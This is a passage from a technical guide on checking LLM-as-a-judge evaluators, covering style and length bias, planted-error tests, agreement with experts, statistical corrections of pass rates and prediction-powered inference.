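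Some verdicts change by chance, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice. They count how often a change of style alters the verdict and subtract how often repetition alone alters it. They call a judge biased if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this difference is above five percentage points.

If polishing changes 15% of a judge's pass/fail verdicts and repetition changes 6%, the difference is 9 points. With 200 answers, the interval runs from roughly 3 to 15 points, and the judge isn't labelled biased because the lower end is below the limit. With 800 answers, the interval narrows to about 6 to 12 points, all above the limit, and the same judge is labelled biased. A small test can therefore miss a biased judge. For medical or legal answers, it's safer to accept a judge only if the upper end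 of the interval is below the limit.

The four versions should also appear in equal numbers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers about images. These judges tended to favour the more informative answer, and were right more than 65% of the time on a dataset where that answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance.

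### Making the versions and checking them

It's best to write both correct versions first and then make the same replacement in each, so that the two wrong versions contain the same error. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a similar method, in which GPT-4.1 writes two responses that must be identical except for the essence of the answer, which it marks with tags.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) publishes a prompt for style edits that lets a model change word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but not claims, numbers, arguments or conclusions. Polishing can make an answer longer, so a developer should keep the polished and plain versions about the same length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise controls for length when it tests other features of style.

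A model may not follow such instructions, so someone must check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, two annotators checked 320 rewritten research ideas and found that 93.1% kept their original substance. Among the 40 rewritten in the most heavily promotional style, 87.5% did. If a judge gives a lower score to a rewrite that did not keep its substance, the score may reflect the lost content.

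*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a limit on output length cut off the hallucinated half of every Turkish item from one of the two models writing the test items. The limit suited the judges' one-token verdicts but was far too short for writing items. Four robustness checks missed the error because they measured only the judges' overall behaviour. The researchers found it by reading the raw text.

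A program can do part of the checking by comparing each wrong version with the correct one and reporting any unplanned difference. Farrow and colleagues had clinicians review a sample, and also had a model check that each planted medical error was of the intended kind, could change the diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the surrounding text grammatically. In a smaller test, an expert can read every error.

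### Confident and hedged wording

Datta and Baitalik (2026) show how important these checks are in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, is a four-version test that compares confident and hedged wording instead of polished and plain wording. It has 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with 5,120 answers in total. GPT-4o mini was given the reference answer when grading each one.

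In a pilot with 80 answers, the judge accepted 95% of correct answers in confident wording but only 60% of those in hedged wording. This looked like a severe bias. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and ran the full test:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 99.8% | 99.9% |
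| Wrong answers accepted | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The second row is calculated from the published error counts. The effect of correctness is 99.6 percentage points, and the effect of confidence is close to zero. The seven "wrong" answers that the judge accepted were not really judging errors, because they gave "Luna" as the name of the Moon, which the benchmark had labelled incorrect.

Pairwise comparison gave a different result. When both answers were correct, the judge chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. When the hedged answer was correct and the confident one wrong, it chose the hedged answer 1,277 times. The judge therefore favoured confident answers almost only when both answers were correct.

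This is reassuring only for a judge with a reference answer and short questions. A judge without a reference answer has more reason to rely on tone. The study tested only one model. The tie-breaking could also do harm in training, because a model that learns from such preferences would learn to leave out "probably" even where a doctor would say it.

### Strong ideas in plain words, weak ideas in grand ones

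*Style Wins, Substance Loses* runs a larger test of this kind on research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 600 ideas from conference papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or an overconfident tone. Others remove the supporting substance, introduce a logical flaw or add real content. Mixed versions change both style and substance, for example by stating a flawed idea with great confidence.

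The table shows how often four general-purpose judges gave the stronger idea a higher score when they had no background literature. In the last column, the stronger idea is written in plain words and the weaker one is presented persuasively.

| Judge | Stronger idea scored higher | Stronger idea scored higher despite the other's packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 75% |
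| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% |

Ties count as failures, so a low figure can mean that the judge gave both ideas the same score. The smallest model did best, which suggests that developers can't choose a judge for this purpose by its size. Giving the judges background literature didn't reliably help. DeepSeek's figure in the last column fell from 75% to 42% when it was given abstracts of papers related to each idea.

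A judge that gives everything the same score would pass a test that changes only style. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to scoring this way. With literature from a fixed pool, style hardly affected its scores, but it also never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one.

Telling a judge to watch out for style didn't solve the problem. Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain, stronger idea in 77% of comparisons with such an instruction, compared with 90% without it (both averaged over the three background settings). Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top thirty, and even modest shifts like these matter to someone choosing ideas to fund.

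### Answers that come with reasoning

Many models now show their reasoning before the answer, which gives a judge more to check but also more fluent text that could sway its verdict. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with and without the reasoning. Two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each answered 500 general-knowledge questions, and the judges reported whether they were certain that each answer was correct.

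The paper reports accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the false acceptance rates:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

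Reasoning from the small model misled the weak judge but helped two of the three strong judges find errors. It also raised Claude's false rejection rate from 9% to 44%. Reasoning from the stronger model misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer.

To separate fluency from facts, researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. When the same sentences came at the end, the share fell only to 39.2%. When one of the opening sentences was false, it fell to 13.4%, so most of the drop came from the interruption rather than the false statement.

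The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Still, a developer whose judge will see the reasoning behind an answer should include such reasoning in the test. In the wrong versions, it should lead naturally to the wrong answer, because a sound argument for 12 months followed by "24 months" would be too easy to catch.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses planted errors to test how well judges assess AI agents that work with patient records. It pairs 416 faulty records of an agent's actions with correct ones. Showing the six judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve their performance overall, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records as unsafe. A test using only faulty records would have missed these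 false alarms. In contrast, the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A combination of LLM judges and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

### Control answers

Before running the full test, a developer can check the two ends of the scale with answers whose scores should be obvious. *GPBam*, the benchmark of German public-law exams, uses three for each of its 81 cases:

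| Control answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model solution itself | 100 |
| The model solution to another case | 0 |
| A restatement of the facts of the case | 0 |

These are the median scores of three judges. The solution to another case is a particularly useful test because an expert wrote it in proper legal style, with plenty of citations, but it answers the wrong question. A judge that rewarded legal-sounding prose would give it some credit. The restatement shares names and details with the case but contains no legal analysis.

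The researchers point out that these are the easy cases. The judges had the model solution in view, so they needed no legal judgement to recognise an answer to another case. The controls also don't show whether an answer scored 60 is better than one scored 50, and the 32 models in the benchmark scored between 4.81 and 76.42. A judge that fails the controls probably has a faulty prompt or can't do the task, but the controls don't test whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a near miss.

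A developer can plant one error in an answer, then two, then three, and check that the score falls each time. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested several scoring methods on increasingly altered answers. Scores from LLM judges generally followed the changes less closely than scores from claim checking, even though the judges had a reference answer.

### Adjusting scores for length

Researchers have also tried to remove the effect of style after the judge has given its verdicts. The best-known method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which revised the popular general benchmark AlpacaEval. In the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, and the score is the model's win rate. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so the same model scored 50% when tested against itself. Asking the tested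 model for as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

The researchers fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

> Probability of a win = σ(model + w × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction)

The model term measures how much better the model is than the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length difference is positive when the model's answer is longer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh levels off, extra words matter less as the length difference grows. The weight w measures how strongly length affects the verdicts.

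The researchers remove the effect of length by setting the length difference to zero and recalculating the win rate. Suppose the model term is −0.5, w is 1, the instruction term is 0 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the model's original probability of winning is σ(0.26), or 56%. Without the length term it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model was favoured only because its answer was longer.

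After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one. The ranking of models also came closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction was incomplete, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected score still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length of answer it was asked for.

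No such adjustment can restore accuracy, because the formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If the two lease answers are equally long, the length term is already zero, so a judge that misses the 24-month limit and prefers the wrong answer will still prefer it after the correction. To add a term for correctness, the developer would need to know which answers are correct, which is what the judge was meant to determine. A higher correlation with Chatbot Arena does not show greater accuracy either, since Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its users may focus more on surface features than on facts.

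A fixed penalty for long answers has another problem, because judges no longer all prefer them. *Judging the Judges* gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
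| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges nearly always chose a complete answer over one cut short, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seems to mark answers down for padding rather than length, and a length penalty would lower the scores of complete answers for no reason.

The effect of answer length also depends on the language and the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people had called two answers equal but a judge hadn't, the judge chose the longer one 53.6% of the time in Yoruba and 79.4% in Spanish. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer on three of the six datasets, but not on one that depends on subjective preferences. A developer should measure the effect of length on their own questions with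 the judge they plan to use.

### Screening judges without expert labels

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe checks that need no expert, using judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They look for missing, constant or out-of-range scores, compare inexpensive local judges with two commercial ones, and test whether judges favour models from their own family and whether changing the judge changes which coach is chosen.

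A local judge passes a metric if its agreement with the two commercial judges isn't detectably different from their agreement with each other. It has to pass at least four of the seven metrics. Two of the three local judges passed six when agreement was measured by rank correlation. The checks also found answers that had been cut off and a commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge detected.

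Passing this screen is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers recognise that, with few answers, even a large difference in agreement may go undetected. The judges can also all make the same mistake, and a language model wrote the coach's training data and reference answers, which no expert checked. DeShong and colleagues present the screen as a way to save experts' time, and they propose a final comparison with experts but have not yet carried it out. The four-version test fits between the screen and that comparison, since it includes facts that an expert has confirmed.

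### How planted errors differ from real mistakes

A judge may do well on planted errors and still miss the mistakes that models make on their own, partly because a planted error often contradicts the rest of the answer. If the opening gives a limit of 24 months but a later example treats a 15-month lease as too long, the judge can find the problem from the contradiction alone. A model that makes this mistake itself will usually apply the 24-month limit throughout, so the developer should carry each planted error through the whole answer.

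The choice of questions can also make the test too easy. If a model wrote the original answers, the test contains only questions that a model could answer, and the judge may well get them right too. The main danger is that the judge and the model it is grading get the same facts wrong. A better test plants errors in expert-written answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

Evidence from programming suggests that planted errors are also less varied than real ones, even when each looks realistic. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared errors written by a model with those of real students. Annotators took 83.7% of the model's submissions for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones. But 68.3% of the model's errors were of two kinds, faulty conditions and faulty boundaries, while 28.3% of the students' submissions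 fitted none of the named categories.

In medicine, how well a judge detects errors depends heavily on the kind of error. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports. All the judging methods detected most of the false findings, but they all undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. On reports where experts had marked the existing errors, most methods counted too many when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more. Planting only wrong numbers would not reveal these problems.

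The best addition to the test is a collection of real mistakes. Whenever a specialist finds an error in a model's answer, the developer can save the answer with a corrected version and use the pair in the next test. These pairs don't separate facts from style as neatly as planted errors do, but they contain the kinds of errors the judge will have to catch.

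## How to check a judge against experts

The planted-error test uses mistakes that the developer chose. To find out how often a judge passes the mistakes that models make on their own, the developer has to compare the judge's grades with specialists' grades on a sample of real answers.

Many studies check their LLM judge against very few people or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three.

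### Choosing the answers

The sample should include answers from every system (a model with its instructions and any search tools) the developer wants to compare, because a judge may be stricter with one than with another. This matters most when the judge and a system belong to the same model family, since they probably have the same knowledge gaps.

The sample also needs plenty of wrong answers, because a judge that misses most errors can still agree with the experts often if most answers are correct. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study by AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge one another's feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 89% of the time if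 90% of the sample were correct, but only about 60% of the time if half were correct.

Picking 50 answers that the judge passed and 50 that it failed, as a developer might do to find wrong answers, distorts the error rates. In the 100-answer example from the first section, 16 of the 73 passed answers were wrong, and so were 24 of the 27 failed ones. At those rates, 50 passed answers would include about 11 wrong ones, and 50 failed answers would include about 44. The judge's false acceptance rate would appear to be 11 out of 55, or 20%, when it is really 16 out of 40, or 40%.

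It is safer to draw most of the sample at random and add some hard questions chosen without looking at the judge's verdicts, such as those that earlier models often got wrong. The developer should report the two parts separately, because the random part gives the error rates to expect in normal use and the hard part shows how much higher they can be on difficult questions.

### Blind grading and disputes

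At least two specialists should grade every answer without discussing it. They shouldn't know which system wrote the answer or how the judge graded it. The MT-Bench study showed that a judge's explanation can change people's minds, so a specialist who reads it first is no longer an independent check. Specialists should also see the answers in random order. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the source model and randomising the order for the judge too.

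The specialists grade each criterion separately, using the same definitions as the judge. When grading accuracy, they should be free to consult the standard, statute or guideline. An accountant who grades from memory could miss a recent amendment, just as the judge might.

Agreement between experts who grade independently shows whether the criterion is clear enough to use. *Build an expert judge*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61. If two accountants' grades fall well short of this, the developer should look for an ambiguous definition before blaming the judge.

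The specialists then discuss their disagreements. They will resolve some quickly because one specialist overlooked a sentence. For the rest, a third specialist can decide, or the developer can set the answer aside. Disputed answers are often the hardest, so leaving them out tends to make the judge look better. The developer should therefore report how many were left out. It also helps to keep the original grades, because they show how much the specialists disagreed before the discussion.

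Finally, the developer divides the graded answers into two sets. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* describes using one set to revise the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human ones, then testing the judge on new inputs. Agreement on the first set will usually be too high, because the developer chose the prompt that did best on it.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

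No single measure covers everything a developer needs to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the judge put the answers in the same order as the experts? | Correlation |
| Does it give them the same labels? | Cohen's kappa |
| Does it pass wrong answers or fail correct ones? | False acceptance and false rejection rates |
| Is it more lenient than the experts overall? | Mean difference (the judge's average score minus the experts') |

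*Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that researchers usually compare judges with people using correlation or plain accuracy, which often overstates agreement because neither allows for chance. Correlation also ignores leniency. Here are invented scores for five answers on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
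| Judge | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The correlation is 1. But if the pass mark is 7, the experts fail the first three answers and the judge passes two of them, a false acceptance rate of 67%. The problem is visible in the mean difference of 3 points. Raising the judge's pass mark to 9 would fix it here, though the developer would have to confirm the new mark on other answers.

The mean difference can also be misleading. If a judge scores wrong answers three points too high and an equal number of correct ones three points too low, the mean difference is zero.

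Kappa doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct. One judge passes all 50 and also 20 of the wrong ones. Another fails all the wrong answers and also 20 of the correct ones. Both have a kappa of 0.6, but the first has a false acceptance rate of 40% and the second a rate of 0%. For medical or legal answers, the developer should always report the false acceptance and false rejection rates alongside kappa.

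### When the experts disagree

Specialists make mistakes too, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them. Suppose two doctors each misgrade 10% of answers, independently of each other. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with either doctor only 90% of the time, and a report would count the other 10% as the judge's errors.

This makes 82% a more useful target than 100%, but matching the level of agreement between experts is weak evidence that a judge is reliable when the experts agree very little. In MedHELM, a medical benchmark covered by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The panel agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but both figures are too low for either the panel or a single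 clinician to be a dependable standard.

High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. If both doctors learned the same outdated dose, they will agree with each other and with a judge that learned it too. Checking answers against written sources helps more here than adding graders with the same training.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer may want to know whether a judge can take the place of one more specialist. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, propose a statistical test for this. With pass/fail grades, it works like this:

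1. At least three specialists and the judge grade the same 50 to 100 answers.
2. The developer leaves out one specialist and uses the others as the standard.
3. For each answer, the developer counts how many of the others agree with the judge and how many agree with the specialist who was left out. Whichever has more agreement wins, and both get credit for a tie.
4. The developer calculates the share of answers on which the judge won or tied, and the same share for the specialist. The specialist's share is then reduced by an allowance, because a specialist's time costs more. The recommended allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled graders and 10 for crowd workers.
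5. If the judge's share is higher than the reduced share by more than chance would explain, the judge beats that specialist.
6. The developer repeats this for each specialist, with a correction because several tests give the judge several chances to win by luck. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three accountants grade 100 answers, and the judge and the first accountant are each compared with the other two. The judge agrees with them better on 10 answers, the first accountant agrees better on 14, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 86% and the accountant's is 90%. The 20-point allowance reduces the accountant's share to 70%, and the judge wins clearly. With the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, the accountant's share would be 80%, and the judge's six-point lead could be due to chance. The judge wins only because of the allowance,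 since its share is lower than the accountant's without it.

A useless judge can also pass the test if nearly all the answers are correct. Suppose all three accountants agree that 90 answers are correct and 10 are wrong, and the judge marks every answer correct. It ties on 90 answers and loses on 10, so its share is 90%. Each accountant's share is 100%, which the allowance lowers to 80%. The judge therefore beats all three accountants, even though its false acceptance rate is 100%. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for uneven labels. A sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers also prevents the problem, because the same judge's share would then be only 50%, below the accountants' 80%.

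In addition, the test measures closeness to the group rather than correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels, the best judge always gives the majority verdict. Such a judge would get a perfect score even though it repeats every mistake the majority makes.

They tested six models on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on a dataset of news summaries, though adding four worked examples helped some models pass on the summaries. Results also varied by criterion. Most models passed when judging whether summaries were coherent and relevant, but failed when judging whether they were fluent and matched the facts in the article. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. A developer should therefore test accuracy separately from other criteria.

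The same three specialists must grade all the answers, which doctors or lawyers may not have time to do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, requires only three grades per answer, and the graders can differ from answer to answer. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers, replaces one of each answer's three human grades with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. The judge passes if, after allowing for chance, the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If the specialists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

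In the accounting example, this version would reject the judge that passes everything. The accountants never disagree, so this version allows no loss of agreement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. There, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. So passing can be a good sign of accuracy, at least when people are as accurate as they were here (94%). When people hardly agree, even random labels can pass, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

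### Correcting a pass rate

Neither test shows how accurate a system is. A judge's raw pass rate doesn't either, because it includes wrong answers the judge passed and leaves out correct ones it failed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the pass rate with a formula epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

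In the 100-answer example, the judge passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a share θ of a system's answers is correct, the pass rate should be:

> Pass rate = 0.95 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the general formula:

> θ = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

The judge passed 73% of the answers, so θ = (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60, which matches the experts' count.

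The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, to a degree that depends on the system's accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates. This judge therefore overstates the accuracy of every system below 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%, and the overstatement is largest for the weakest systems.

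### When a second system is more fluent

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. Suppose a developer compares system A, the system above, with a more fluent system B. Only 50% of B's answers are correct, but they are so well written that the judge passes 60% of the wrong ones. It still passes 95% of the correct ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
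| Correct answers | 60% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| Raw pass rate | 73% | 77.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 68% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 60% | 50% |

B's raw pass rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%, so B seems to lead by 4.5 points even though it is less accurate. Correcting B's pass rate with A's error rates gives (0.775 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 68%, which widens the false lead. Only B's own error rates give its correct accuracy, (0.775 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 50%.

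A reader would probably trust the 68% more than the raw figure because it looks like a careful adjustment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could affect the judge differently across datasets and invalidate the correction. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. That could help with length, but answers are harder to group by fluency, so it's safer to measure the error rates for each system.

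Something similar happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large as one of two judges. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
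| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner by a wide margin, and its confidence interval was far from the true value. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

To detect such problems, Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates) for each system. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies small errors. In the biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

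In the invented example, J is 0.55 for system A and 0.35 for system B. But if experts grade only 100 answers from each system, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.42. Because this interval includes zero, the developer could easily conclude that the judge treats both systems alike. Fiedler warns that an interval including zero isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both systems. On maths questions, the intervals included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear winner between two models whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

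Experts may not have to grade every system, however. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction fitted to human grades for five of the 14 systems. Its largest error was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the judges. The correction took about 200 hours of human grading, and all the systems were doing the same narrow task. A developer with grades for only one system can't see how much the error rates vary between systems.

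### Error rates from a small sample

Even the right system's error rates are only estimates. In the 100-answer example, the false acceptance rate of 40% comes from just 40 wrong answers, of which the judge passed 16. For small samples like this, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure before calculating the interval:

> Adjusted rate = (16 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 0.405
>
> 95% interval = 0.405 ± 1.96 × √(0.405 × 0.595 / 42) = 0.405 ± 0.148

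The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Reducing the margin to five points either way would take about 370 wrong answers. If 40% of answers are wrong, experts would have to grade more than 900 to find that many. Even if the judge had rejected all 40 wrong answers, the true rate at which it accepts wrong answers could still be about 7%.

This uncertainty carries over to the corrected pass rate. Suppose the judge grades thousands more answers from system A and again passes 73%. With error rates from the original 100 answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of 60%, with an interval of 47% to 73%. The experts' grades for those 100 answers alone give a narrower interval, about 50% to 70%, even though they cover thousands fewer answers.

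This isn't unusual with current judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven of them on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human grading alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier case, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. The intervals are reliable if their assumptions hold. In repeated tests on six models from Chatbot Arena, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

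### Combining a few expert grades with many judge grades

A method called prediction-powered inference often makes better use of the same expert grades. It starts with the experts' result on a small random sample and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw. The version Fiedler uses, PPI++, can be written like this:

> Estimated accuracy = share the experts marked correct + w × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the experts' sample)

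Suppose the judge grades 2,000 answers from system B and passes 77%. Experts grade 100 of them and find 50% correct, while the judge passes 79% of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is slightly higher on the sample than on the full set, so 50% may be a little too high. With w = 1, the basic form of the method, the estimate is 0.50 + (0.77 − 0.79) = 0.48, or 48%. With w = 0.5, it is 49%.

The judge's leniency with system B hardly matters because it raises both pass rates by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. PPI++ sets w to make the estimate as precise as possible. w is close to 1 for a good judge and close to 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' result.

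The table shows how much this helps in the invented example. It gives the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when experts grade 100 answers from each system and the judge grades a very large number.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | ±9.6 | ±9.8 |
| Pass rate corrected with the system's own error rates | ±12.6 | ±21.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | ±8.2 | ±9.8 |
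| Prediction-powered inference, best w | ±7.6 | ±8.9 |

For system A, the best version of the estimate is as precise as one from about 158 expert grades without a judge. For system B, the equivalent is only about 121 grades, because fluent answers mislead the judge so easily. Using the judge doesn't replace most of the experts' work, but its grades cost little and its leniency doesn't bias the estimate.

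In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to find the right winner with either judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead of 4.8 points falls below that interval, so a better formula can't fully make up for a poor judge.

The method also depends on a representative sample. If the developer adds extra wrong answers to the experts' set, the estimated accuracy will be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works in this case, as long as the added answers are as hard for the judge as the system's other mistakes. This is another reason to keep the random and hard parts of the sample separate. The random part can be used for prediction-powered inference, and the extra wrong answers can show which errors the judge misses.

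### What to report

A reader can't interpret a pass rate without knowing how the developer checked the judge. Based on Fiedler's checklist and the calculations above, a report on systems A and B should give:

- the raw pass rates and the corrected estimates, with the name of the correction method
- the number of correct and wrong answers that experts graded for each system
- the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each system, with confidence intervals
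- the difference in Youden's J between the systems, also with an interval
- what the intervals account for, such as the choice of questions, the limited number of expert grades or changes between runs

The developer should also calculate an interval for the difference in accuracy between the two systems, rather than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If both systems answered the same questions, a hard question will often lower both scores, and comparing the systems question by question removes some of that shared variation. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

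When the error rates are high or differ between systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method with the most favourable result. For systems A and B, 100 expert grades each wouldn't be enough to show reliably which is better. The true difference between them is 10 points, and even with PPI++, the margin of error on that difference would be around 12 points if the two samples are independent.

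### Google's audit and when to repeat the check

An expert check covers one judge and one set of systems at one point in time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's October 2026 guidance for auditing judges in three parts.

The first part tests stability. The developer has the judge score the same output several times and measures how much the scores vary. According to the guidance, large swings suggest the rubric is too ambiguous. This check needs no experts, but a judge that always passes the 24-month lease limit would get a perfect stability score.

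For the second part, Google recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, such as kappa, because a lenient judge can seem accurate while missing most errors when most of the test answers are valid. The AICET figures illustrate this problem.

The third part is to use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, and at least two different models should grade the same output so that the developer can compare their results. Google suggests that this can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. A sudden increase in disagreement could work as an alarm, since it means that something has changed. Continued agreement is less reassuring, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often make the same mistakes.

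How much new expert work a change requires depends on what has changed:
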